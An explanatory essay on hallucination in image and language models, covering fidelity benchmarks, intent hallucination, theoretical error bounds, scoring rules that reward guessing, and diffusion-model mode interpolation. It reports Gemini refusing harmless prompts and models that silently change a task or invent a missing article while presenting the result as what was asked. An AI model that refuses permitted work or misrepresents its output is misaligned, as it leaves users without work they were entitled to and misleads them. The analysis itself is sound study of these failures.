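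The judge can be wrong too. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) tested one on 117 difficult questions, and its direct answers matched people's on only 68.4% of them. Agreement rose to 91.5% when software first marked the evidence, for instance by drawing a box around each object, and an ordinary program counted the boxes. Text inside the picture can also mislead a judge. The programmer Simon Willison requested a crowded scene containing a raccoon with a ham radio, then had Claude Opus 4.7 look for it. The model answered that there was at least one raccoon, though it couldn't definitively find one with a radio. Willison attributes this to an instruction card drawn in the corner of the picture.

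Questions taken from the prompt also miss additions. An unrequested sunset does not lower the score if no question concerns the sky. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) therefore adds four yes/no questions about unrequested styles, and uses a second, independent judge to answer the fidelity questions.

Human ratings are the standard for all these checks, but they are expensive and depend on what the raters are asked. Kamath and colleagues asked separately whether a picture matched the prompt and whether it looked good, and even so, their three annotators all agreed on only 85.1% of pictures. Public leaderboards usually ask people which of two pictures they prefer, so their scores mix fidelity with beauty. On one such leaderboard, reported in *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, Google's Nano Banana 2 had 1,280 points and Nano Banana Pro had 1,238, which implies that people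 would prefer Nano Banana 2's picture about 56% of the time. But Nano Banana Pro scored almost twice as high as Nano Banana 2 on Hu and colleagues' test of strict fidelity.

### Scores in 2026

The original GenEval benchmark no longer separates the best models. Human raters scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at 96.7% on it in 2025, using rewritten prompts. On the longer prompts of GenEval 2, the best model that year got every part right only 35.8% of the time. Some of this drop is due to prompt length, which also makes errors more likely in long written answers. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each part would get every part right on only about 60% of ten-part prompts.

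Hu and colleagues wrote 801 deliberately hard prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. A picture must first pass some easy questions, such as whether it shows many dice. The strict score is the percentage of scored tasks in which the picture then passes every hard question.

| System | Overall | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9 | 17.1 | 11.2 |
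| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 15.1 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | 14.9 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 12.4 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| FLUX.2 dev (open weights) | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 40.8 | 26.7 |

These figures don't describe everyday requests, and they may overstate how well the weaker models did. When the software could not locate the evidence in a picture, Hu and colleagues left that task out of the model's score, and this happened more often with low-scoring models.

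The rewriting result shows how hard it can be to tell where a mismatch arises. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score on tasks that require a calculation rose from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because the language model worked out the answer first (such as which numbers the dice should show) and the image model only had to draw it. Many of the original failures were therefore failures to work out what the prompt required. On spatial tasks, however, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. A second rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference overall.

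The last row of the table comes from a language model that writes a program to draw the picture. A program can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times, which may explain its large lead on quantities. However, an automatic judge of aesthetics gave its pictures 4.61 out of 10, against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

Rankings also change with the subject. On the natural-science illustrations in *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), the older GPT Image 2 ranked first for following instructions, averaging 0.664 to Nano Banana Pro's 0.629. On Hu and colleagues' prompts, GPT Image 2 scored 10.2, less than half of Nano Banana Pro's score.

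### Intent hallucination in text

Text generators also neglect parts of a request. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, call this intent hallucination and define it in terms of constraints, short statements that each express one requirement of the query. The model may respond as if it had received a different set of constraints, either leaving one out (omission) or adding something the user never supplied (misinterpretation). The response can be an intent hallucination even if every statement in it is true.

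Ĉ(q) cannot be observed directly, so the Constraint Score is based on the response. A language model splits the query into mandatory constraints (place, time, subject and action), important ones (quantities and qualifiers) and optional ones (everything else, including exclusions), with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The score is the total weight of the satisfied constraints divided by the total weight of all constraints, times 10.

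One of Hao and colleagues' queries is for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. Suppose the answer is Juan Sebastián Elcano, Olivier van Noort and Francis Drake. All three made the voyage, but Drake was born in England. The query's four mandatory constraints, one quantity and one exclusion have a total weight of 15. The answer fails only the exclusion, which has a weight of 1, so it scores 14/15 × 10, or 9.3, which Hao and colleagues class as strong adherence. That seems too lenient, since the user explicitly excluded explorers born in England. Hao and colleagues also report the share of responses with a perfect 10, a stricter measure that would count this answer as a failure.

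Hao and colleagues' dataset, FaithQA, contains 20,068 queries. Of these, 5,000 test for omission, with 3,000 factual questions and 2,000 writing tasks, such as a poem with exactly seven words in each line. The other 15,068 test for misinterpretation by asking a model to compare or assess several texts, one of which is missing. The model should point out the missing text or refuse to answer. Hao and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on samples of 150 questions, so the results don't show how current systems perform.

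| Task | GPT-4o, share perfect | Range across seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Factual lists | .49 | .20 to .57 |
| Stories | .38 | .08 to .38 |
| Poems | .40 | .07 to .60 |
| Assessing a response, one text missing | .09 | .07 to .29 |
| Relating three articles, one missing | .12 | .07 to .22 |
| Summarising three articles, one missing | .06 | .04 to .11 |

Models had the most trouble when a text the prompt referred to was missing. Some changed the task without saying so. For example, when the query that a response was meant to answer was missing, they judged how well the response summarised an article instead. Others invented the missing article. In the factual lists, models tended to choose famous names that broke one of the prompt's constraints.

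Hao and colleagues conclude that performance consistently declines as constraints accumulate, but their table shows a decline in only 16 of 21 comparisons between easy and hard factual questions. The other five show an increase, including a rise from .48 to .66 for Llama 3 70B on culture. They also built the harder questions around less familiar subjects, so obscurity could explain part of the decline. There is stronger evidence for their measure, which had a mean squared error of 0.50 on 1,000 responses that people also scored, compared with 4.72 for a language model that graded each response as a whole.

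Fact-checking would have missed many of these failures, though how many depends heavily on the model. Among imperfect answers to hard technology questions, 97.6% of those from Llama 3 8B were factually accurate, compared with 14.1% of those from Claude 3.5.

### Google's pictures of historical figures

In these tests the researchers decide what the prompt requires, but developers and users can disagree about that, as they did over Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported that three weeks after Google added a feature for generating pictures of people, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that the chatbot would not draw white people. Google suspended the feature. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased and offensive responses "completely unacceptable" in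 a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024).

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained what went wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who requests football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted the refusals or the inaccurate historical pictures.

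He doesn't specify what the tuning changed. If Google's software added words about diversity to the prompt, the generator may have drawn exactly what the final prompt described, and the mismatch arose before the generator ran. If Google trained the generator further, the mismatch arose inside it. A user would see the same picture in both cases.

Whether a generated picture is wrong depends on whose intent it is judged against. A prompt for a Viking warrior, for example, doesn't mention skin colour. A user illustrating a history lesson expects the historical setting to determine it, while another user may want a deliberately modern cast. The developer has a general aim for all users, and a varied set of pictures can serve that aim even if one user dislikes one picture.

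Raghavan's own rule lets the developer vary what a user leaves open, but requires accuracy where the prompt names a particular kind of person or a historical context. This seems right. The Viking pictures failed by that standard because the developer's general aim overrode a detail the context had already determined. Someone must still judge what a context determines, and a user who wanted the modern cast would now have to request it.

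The refusals also failed the user, but they were not hallucinations, because they contained no picture that could misrepresent anything.

### Hallucination or failure to follow instructions?

Many researchers count prompt mismatch as hallucination. Chen and colleagues include a triangular clock in place of an oval one and a computer mouse above a book instead of to its right, and Yang and colleagues take the same view. The best argument for this is that text and picture disagree in the same way whether a model writes a caption mentioning five apples for a picture of four, which is a hallucination, or draws four apples when the prompt mentions five. The same kind of checker can also handle both cases. Yang and colleagues' checker was right about 82.6% of claims in captions and 81.4% of claims in prompts.

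The objection is that a prompt gives an instruction, whereas a caption describes something and can therefore be false. A surveyor's drawing is false if it shows four windows on a house that has five, but a builder who puts in four windows when the plan shows five has made a mistake, not a false statement. On this view, the picture of four apples misrepresents nothing, and the generator only failed to follow an instruction. Much of the literature on testing describes mismatches this way. *Imag-Eval* (2026) scores counts, colours and positions as instruction following, and *FiRe* (2026) describes a harder successor to GenEval in the same terms.

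The objection holds for a picture on its own, but people rarely receive one on its own. A chatbot that returns a picture of four apples under the words "Here are your five apples" has made a false statement as well as a poor picture. Even without the caption, it offers the picture as an answer to the request, which is enough for a hallucination under the working definition used so far. The same definition excludes some of the responses that Hao and colleagues collected, in which a model admitted that its answer didn't meet the request or labelled an invented article as hypothetical. In those cases the model failed to follow instructions but didn't present its answer as what the prompt asked for.

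Whether prompt mismatches count as hallucinations affects how people read a hallucination rate. If a company adds a good prompt rewriter, its pictures may contain the right number of apples far more often. Its hallucination rate then falls under the broad definition, even though its chatbot invents as many court rulings as before. The remedies also differ, since searching the web can correct a false date but won't make an image generator draw a fifth apple. Users can check the number of apples against their own request, whereas someone who asks about a court ruling usually does so because they don't know the answer.

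## Why language models produce plausible falsehoods

A false answer about a birthday or a court ruling usually looks just like a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. These errors are plausible because each answer has the same form as a correct one.

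Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, published a revised version of their work in *Nature* in 2026. The paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explains plausible falsehoods in two steps. First, pretraining produces models that make up certain facts, even if the training text contains no errors. Developers then use tests that give no credit for "I don't know" to compare and select models, so guessing persists through later training that could have removed it.

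### Recognising a valid statement

The first step begins with a task that Kalai and colleagues call "Is it valid?", which looks easier than writing. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, receives a statement such as "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" and has to label it valid or invalid. Half of the test statements are valid and come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors.

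A language model can do this task without further training, because it gives every text a probability. Let E be the set of plausible errors, V the set of valid texts, and |E| and |V| the number of texts in each. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Theorem 1 connects the model's mistakes as a classifier to its mistakes as a writer:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

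Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that it mislabels. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to those same texts.

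The proof shows why generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model must have given that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

Now suppose the classifier rejects valid statements. The model gave each of them a low probability, although together they may be common in the training distribution. If the model is calibrated, the total probability it gives to low-probability texts still matches their total in the training distribution. The valid texts among them can account for only a little of that total, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors.

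The birthday of a single person who never appears in the training text is a good check on the theorem. The model has no information about the date, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is slightly below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

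Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it pushes models towards calibration. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that every plausible text is either valid or an error. Real training text does contain errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further. That seems likely, but the theorem does not cover it.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Theorem 1 predicts many errors only where valid statements are hard to recognise. Pretrained models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words. National capitals follow no such pattern, but the training text repeats each of them many times. (The "Sydney" answers in the earlier example arose because the training text contained the mistake.) But no pattern predicts most people's birthdays, and many appear in the training text only once, perhaps in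 an obituary.

Kalai and colleagues measure this with the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. If the data contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once, the singleton rate is 20%. The next birthday statement from the same source then has about a 20% chance of being about someone new, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing.

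The model has no information about these new people. If it is calibrated, it still names a date about as often as its training text does, and that date is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%. The model may well have memorized the birthdays that appeared only once in its training data. Their number matters because it indicates how many other birthdays are missing from that data.

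The exact bound, Theorem 3, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is about 18% minus δ for 100 million examples and about 8% minus δ for one million, so "at least about 20%" requires a very large training set. The bound could not be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated procedure whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

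Theorem 3 needs stronger assumptions than Theorem 1. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the questions in the training data. Birthdays fit these assumptions fairly well, but most knowledge doesn't, because facts about a person or place tend to be related.

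Language models are notorious for inventing book and article references. Yet publishers and authors repeat real references in many places, so few should appear only once in the training data. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum hallucination rate, but facts that appear only once can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

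A poor fit between model and task can also cause errors where a clear rule exists. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the correct answer is 1. The model receives tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters awkward. An extreme case is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only the words "out of" both times. It therefore has no way to determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and must be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common.

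### Unavoidable for which systems?

A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and Theorem 1 allows for this. Suppose the training text answers birthday questions 90% of the time and declines 10% of the time. A model that always declines assigns probability 1 to a response that has probability 0.1 in the training text, so δ is 0.9, which is enough to cancel the bound. The theorem therefore applies to models that answer about as often as their training text does, which is what pretraining aims for. Later training can change how often a model answers.

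Giving up calibration is not enough by itself, according to Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*. They use an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which a model produces statements without a prompt and every training statement is true. A model's innovation rate is the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. A false statement must be new, since everything in the training data is true. Das and Srivastava prove a near-converse, that a model which produces new statements almost certainly produces false ones:

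hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(f × |U|)), with probability at least 1 − f

K is the largest number of facts the world can contain, |U| is the number of possible statements absent from the training data, and f is the chance that the bound fails. Suppose there are at most 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, and 10% of the model's output is new. Then, with 95% probability, at least 9.8% of its output is false. The formula does not include the size of the training set, so more data helps only if it changes the quantities that the formula does include.

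This result relies heavily on assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but false for arithmetic. A model may never have seen "417 + 386 = 803", but if it has learned to add, it can give this sum a much higher probability than "417 + 386 = 804". So the theorem strengthens the case about arbitrary facts, but it doesn't show that a model can only guess whenever a statement is new.

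Das and Srivastava also tested the idea on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But their judges decided only whether each output could be a review, not whether it was true. They add that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

In *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that even a model with unlimited capacity, trained to the lowest possible loss, would still hallucinate. Their main proof uses squared error, for which the best single prediction is an average. If a museum opens at 8 o'clock in summer and at 12 in winter, and the two are equally common in the data, the best prediction is 10, a time when it never opens. They show that such cases exist and, under further assumptions, derive a minimum rate of hallucination.

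The argument is weak for language models. A language model gives "8" and "12" a probability of one half each and then picks one, so it need not output "10". Liu, Hu and colleagues also offer a version of the argument for the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, but it treats the whole list of probabilities as the output. That list matches neither museum timetable, but users don't receive it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a language model that perfectly matched the distribution of error-free training text would produce no falsehoods.

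Their experiment with text is also inconclusive. They trained two small Qwen models further on 600 question-answer pairs and compared the models' answers with common misconceptions. The answers became more similar to the misconceptions, with the larger model's score rising from 0.187 to about 0.21. However, they measured similarity by matching strings of characters, which doesn't show whether an answer is false.

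In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) uses a classical result about computation to explain that declining to answer also has limits. A formal theory that covers ordinary arithmetic can prove some statements, refute others, and do neither for the rest. A program could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and answer when it finds one. If neither exists, the search would never end, and no general rule can determine when the program should stop.

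Therefore, a program that always stops and never answers wrongly must sometimes decline to answer about a statement that the theory can prove or refute. Imamura presents this as a restatement of known mathematics. The result concerns the worst case. It doesn't prevent a system from being right about every birthday on a finite list, and it doesn't estimate how often a chatbot will be wrong.

None of these results makes hallucination unavoidable for a finished product. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that it is not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". For example, a product could answer birthday questions from a checked list and decline all others. It would make no errors about birthdays but would be much less useful than a chatbot that also answers from memory.

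Searching the web lets a model answer more questions, but some birthdays are not published anywhere, and a search can return a page with false information. A product still has to decline some questions, and greater knowledge can make it harder to tell which ones. In OpenAI's example, a model that has no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model that has some must estimate whether its answer would be correct.

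### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues next argue that most tests of language models reward guessing. These tests report accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. If a model has even a 1% chance of being right, guessing has a higher expected score than declining, so a developer who selects models by accuracy will favour those that guess.

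"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, gives a little. But its instructions allow 5 or 6 points out of 10 for a fair response that contains hallucinations, and only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know".

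Comparing models by accuracy alone can be misleading. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it made almost four times as many errors.

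A long-established remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error costs L points, then a model that is right with probability p can expect this score from guessing:

p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining scores 0, guessing beats declining on average only when the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. At 60% confidence, guessing averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2 with a penalty of 1, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 with a penalty of 3, where declining is better.

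No single penalty suits every question, since a wrong limit for an elevator is worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question. The model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. When they told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, it almost stopped declining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Much of its apparent disadvantage against o4-mini had come from declining to answer rather than from a lack of knowledge.

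This evidence shows that common tests reward guessing, but it does not show how much of the guessing in current models the tests have caused. Measuring this would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. The pressure to guess is not overwhelming, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined 63% of these questions and had lower accuracy as a result. Open rubrics have a practical limit because users rarely state how confident an answer must be.

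### Error rates on SimpleQA and PopQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would favour a method for reducing hallucinations. They used four leading models of the time and a simple consistency check. The model answers the question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, the software returns the first answer; otherwise it declines. (Semantic entropy, a related method, measures how much the meanings of several answers differ.)

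The table shows the results when the question did not mention scoring. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores by subtraction, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
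| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check reduced the errors of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 by about two-thirds and those of Claude Opus 4.5 by a third, but it lowered accuracy for all four. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score, raising GPT-5's, for example, from 0.18 to 0.30. It also helped slightly with no penalty, but there the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

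All four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the check, every model's average score was negative at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. An open rubric can therefore reveal overconfidence, but it does not remove it.

The questions are obscure, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday use. Kalai and colleagues also used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is not a fair ranking. The figures do not cover the newer models released since February.

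Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried a similar approach on PopQA, a test that emphasises little-known facts. Their prompt announced 1 point for a correct answer, a loss of 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. It also asked the model to state its confidence and gave it five principles about truthfulness and responsibility. Multiplying out their published rates gives these results for GPT-5 mini:

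| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| Announced points, confidence and principles | 36% | 20% | 44% |

The longer prompt removed more than half of the errors while keeping most of the correct answers. But for this model, the simpler method of discarding the answers with the lowest stated confidence did slightly better, with about 18% wrong answers and the same number unanswered.

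Zong and colleagues consider the plain "I don't know" instruction too cautious, and GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right when given that instruction. Yet under the scoring rule in their own prompt, the plain instruction scores about 0.45 points per question and the longer prompt about 0.34. Whether a model declines too often depends on how serious an error is. The plain instruction was also unreliable across models, since Meta's Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions with it.

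### Inside the decision to answer

A model may guess because nothing inside it distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't, or because it has that information and answers anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They took 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The collections mix answerable questions with questions that have no definite answer or whose supporting text lacks the answer. They did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when Kalai's birthday is.

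Nguyen and colleagues compared the model's internal scores for the first token of its reply. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase like "I don't know". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin contains information about whether a question is answerable. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in a Gemma model. In these cases, the model leaned towards answering a question it should have declined.

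To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) and each feed-forward block (a part that processes each token's information separately). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then noted which gates resisted added pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. A median of 5.2% of the parts had gates that resisted, and the researchers call these parts the commit-abstain circuit.

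The parts of the network that favour answering tend to come earlier than those that favour declining. Over about the first two-thirds of the network, they outnumbered the parts that favour declining by more than two to one, and the running totals became nearly equal only towards the end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a push towards answering builds up first and that a later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

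Amplifying the parts supports this account. Strengthening those that favour declining up to threefold reduced wrongly attempted answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongly withheld answers from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the parts that favour answering had the opposite effect and, at extreme levels, nearly eliminated wrongly withheld answers. Extreme amplification of the parts that favour declining never eliminated wrongly attempted answers.

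Removing parts gave a less tidy result. Without the parts that supposedly favour answering, the models switched from declining to answering in 31.7% of cases and from answering to declining in only 3.4%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also help to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so removing them makes the models worse at telling the two apart. This explanation is plausible, but it means "favours answering" is an incomplete description of what the parts do.

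The order also differs from the one Anthropic described in Claude, where declining to answer is the default and signs of familiarity switch it off. The two studies used different models, methods and questions, so both accounts could be right.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate network to decide, from the circuit's activity alone, whether a model should answer. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. Wrongly withheld answers fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, so the gain did not come from declining all questions more often. The network also improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two collections of questions it had not been trained on. At least these models sometimes guess at unanswerable questions even though the information needed to decline is present before they produce the first word.

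## Why image models produce impossible or invented details

An image generator can draw a six-fingered hand without misreading anyone's request. Many research models take no prompt at all, so their errors are separate from failures to follow one. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, count a generated sample x as a hallucination if it lies outside the support of the true distribution q:

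q(x) ≤ ε

Here ε is zero or very small. A hand in a pose missing from the training set is not a hallucination if it is still quite probable under the distribution.

Aithal and colleagues studied such errors by training a model on small black-and-white pictures they had designed, so they knew exactly which pictures were possible. Each picture was divided into three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of 50%. No training picture could contain the same shape twice, but about 5% of the pictures the trained model generated did.

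### Samples that land between clusters

Aithal and colleagues attribute such pictures to mode interpolation, in which a model produces a sample that lies between two modes, or clusters of similar examples, and belongs to neither.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, use a simple example in which each "picture" is a single number drawn from one of three narrow bell curves. The curves are centred at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.035. They define the support as everything within six standard deviations of a centre, so the first cluster ends at 1.21 and the second begins at 1.29. A generated value of 1.25 falls between them, so it counts as a hallucination.

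The score function pushes samples towards more probable values. For these clusters, its exact value changes sign over a distance of 0.02, from about −189 at 1.24 to about +189 at 1.26. It therefore pushes a sample at 1.24 strongly down towards 1.0 and a sample at 1.26 equally strongly up towards 1.5.

Neural networks tend to learn a more gradual change. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network has the correct scores of −163 at 1.2 and +163 at 1.3 but joins them with a straight line. Its score at 1.24 is then about −33, roughly a sixth of the correct strength. A sample at 1.24 moves too slowly and may still be in the gap when generation ends. If the outputs follow this learned score, the ratio of values near 1.25 to values near 1.2 is about 80 times what it should be.

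The problem arises late in generation. Aithal and colleagues found the mismatch mainly in the last 20 of 1,000 steps. Earlier, while a sample is still very noisy, the clusters blur together and the exact score is smooth as well.

The researchers trained a model on 50,000 values clustered around 1, 2 and 3. They then generated 100 million samples, some of which fell between neighbouring clusters, where there were no training values. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell in the widened gap. Training on more data also reduced the number of samples between clusters. With 25 clusters arranged in a grid, the model generated samples between nearest neighbours but not between clusters further apart.

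When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's score with the exact one and ran the same generation procedure, no samples fell between the clusters. This is the strongest evidence that, for these toy data, the errors come from the network's approximation of the score and not from the step-by-step removal of noise.

The evidence for pictures is less direct. Averaging two pictures pixel by pixel gives a faint double exposure, not a clean picture with two squares. Aithal and colleagues therefore suggest that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. In their two-dimensional map of the network's activity, pictures with two squares lie between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. This is weak evidence because the map is a t-SNE plot, which can distort distances.

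They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of complete hands against a white background, and some of the generated hands had six to eight fingers. These photographs showed every hand clearly, so the popular explanation for bad hands, that training photographs often show them small or partly hidden (for example, behind a cup), can't be complete. But the result doesn't show that interpolation was the cause.

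Many hallucinations can be detected from the generation process. At each step, the network's prediction implies an estimate of the finished picture. This estimate settles for most good samples but keeps changing for most hallucinated ones. By discarding the samples whose estimates changed most, Aithal and colleagues removed 95% of the hallucinated pictures of shapes and kept 95% of the good ones. On about 130 generated hands that they labelled themselves, the figures were 80% and 81%.

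### Making the score smoother or sharper

If smoothing causes hallucinations, making the score smoother should produce more of them. Bhosale and colleagues tested this in two ways on the clusters at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They penalised large weights in the network, which forces it to learn a simpler function, and trained it on fewer examples. Both changes made the learned score smoother and put more generated values outside the support. This is better evidence than a correlation, but both changes also make a network worse in general, so more than smoothness varied.

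The amount of data mattered for pictures too. On a version of the shapes dataset, cutting the training set to a quarter of its size raised the share of invalid pictures from 29.5% to 89.7%. For photographs of hands, where the exact score is unknown, Bhosale and colleagues estimated the network's error. This estimate accounted statistically for 44% of the variation in hallucination.

They also prove a proposition about the probability density p that the model gives to a point outside the support:

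p ≥ C × exp(−S × d − L × d²/2)

Here d is the distance to the support, C is the lowest density the model gives to any point in the support, and S is the largest size of the learned score. L measures how abruptly the score can change from point to point. A smoother score has a smaller L, which raises the right-hand side.

The proposition proves a positive lower bound on the density the model gives to points outside the support, and this bound shrinks with distance. It gives no upper bound, so it cannot show that a sharper score reduces hallucinations, because lowering the minimum need not lower the actual density. The lower bound can also be far below the actual density. With the exact score for the three clusters, the density at 1.25 is about 10⁻³ times the density at 1.21, but the formula guarantees only that it is at least about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ times that density.

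The evidence for sharpening the score therefore comes from experiments. Bhosale and colleagues added a training penalty for scores that change too gradually and made it strongest for the last steps of generation. The table shows the share of hallucinated samples.

| Test | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional clusters | 0.0052% | 0.0027% |
| Two-dimensional grid of clusters | 1.18% | 1.08% |
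| Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% |
| Playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| Hands | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| Hands, model working on compressed pictures | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Chess positions | 71.0% | 56.0% |

The penalty helped in every case, but by very different amounts. The gain on hands was much smaller for the model that works on compressed pictures, as Stable Diffusion does. The rates for pictures come from only 600 samples each. Too strong a penalty raised the hallucination rate again because it interfered with learning to remove noise.

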